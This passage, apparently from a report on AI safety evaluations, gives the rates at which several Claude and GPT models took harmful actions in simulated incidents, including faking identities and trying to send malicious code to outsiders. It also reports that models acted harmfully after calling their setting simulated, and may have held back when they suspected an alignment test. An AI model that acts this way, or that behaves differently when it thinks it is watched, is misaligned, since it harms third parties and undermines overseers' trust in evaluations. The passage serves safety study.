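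Newer Claude models behaved better in simulated versions of these incidents. The table gives the percentage of runs with harmful behaviour in two tests. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, while AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Anthropic's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 60 |
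| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 8 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0.3 |

AISI also recorded attempts in 32% of runs with GPT-6 Astra and 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real systems. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. In AISI's test, the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and may have held back for that reason. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

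Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says that nothing is real. Mythos 5 said this while it was on the real internet, so an agent's statement that its surroundings are simulated can't establish that it would stop its actions if they were real.
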